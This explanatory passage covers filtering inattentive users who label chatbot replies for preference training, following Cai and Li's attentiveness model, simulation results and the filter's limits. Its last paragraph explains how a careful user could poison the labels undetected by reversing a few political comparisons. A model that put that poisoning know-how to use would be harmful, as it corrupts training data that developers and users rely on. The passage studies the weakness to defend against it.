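Developers can check hired labelers by including comparisons with known answers or by showing the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that neither check works well for ordinary users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to answer the same question twice. For example, ChatGPT sometimes gives a user two replies to choose between. She knows what she wanted from her prompt, but may click without reading them.

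Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. If people who read carefully prefer the stronger model's reply with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right).$$

Attentiveness, $\eta$, runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful reading, and $\mu$ is the probability that a careful user picks the stronger model. With $\mu = 0.74$, a careful user picks the stronger model about 37 times out of 50 and a random clicker about 25 times. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness from that user's choices and discards the labels of the least attentive. The developer needs to know $\mu$ from another source, because careful users with $\mu = 0.6$ produce the same pattern of choices as careless users with $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$.

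The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model in place of careful readers. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their labels. In four tests, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both replies in a comparison came from the same model, because careful and careless users alike picked each side equally often.

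The filter has the same difficulty with minorities. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style half the time picks the stronger model about 25 times out of 50, as a random clicker would. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the average preference differs between them. They also suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges. But if users learned that the reward depended on choosing the stronger model, they could earn it by recognizing that model's style without judging the replies.

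*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) relies on users even more directly, training shopping agents on customers' actions and conversational instructions instead of curated comparisons. Customers can judge well whether an agent found what they wanted, but if the agent also serves the store, they have a reason to hide how much they would pay.

An attention filter does little against a careful user with an agenda. Suppose she answers 45 comparisons honestly and reverses her answers to five about politics. With $\mu = 0.74$, she picks the stronger model about 35 times out of 50 instead of 37. Chance often causes a difference that large, so the filter would probably keep all her labels, including the five false ones.
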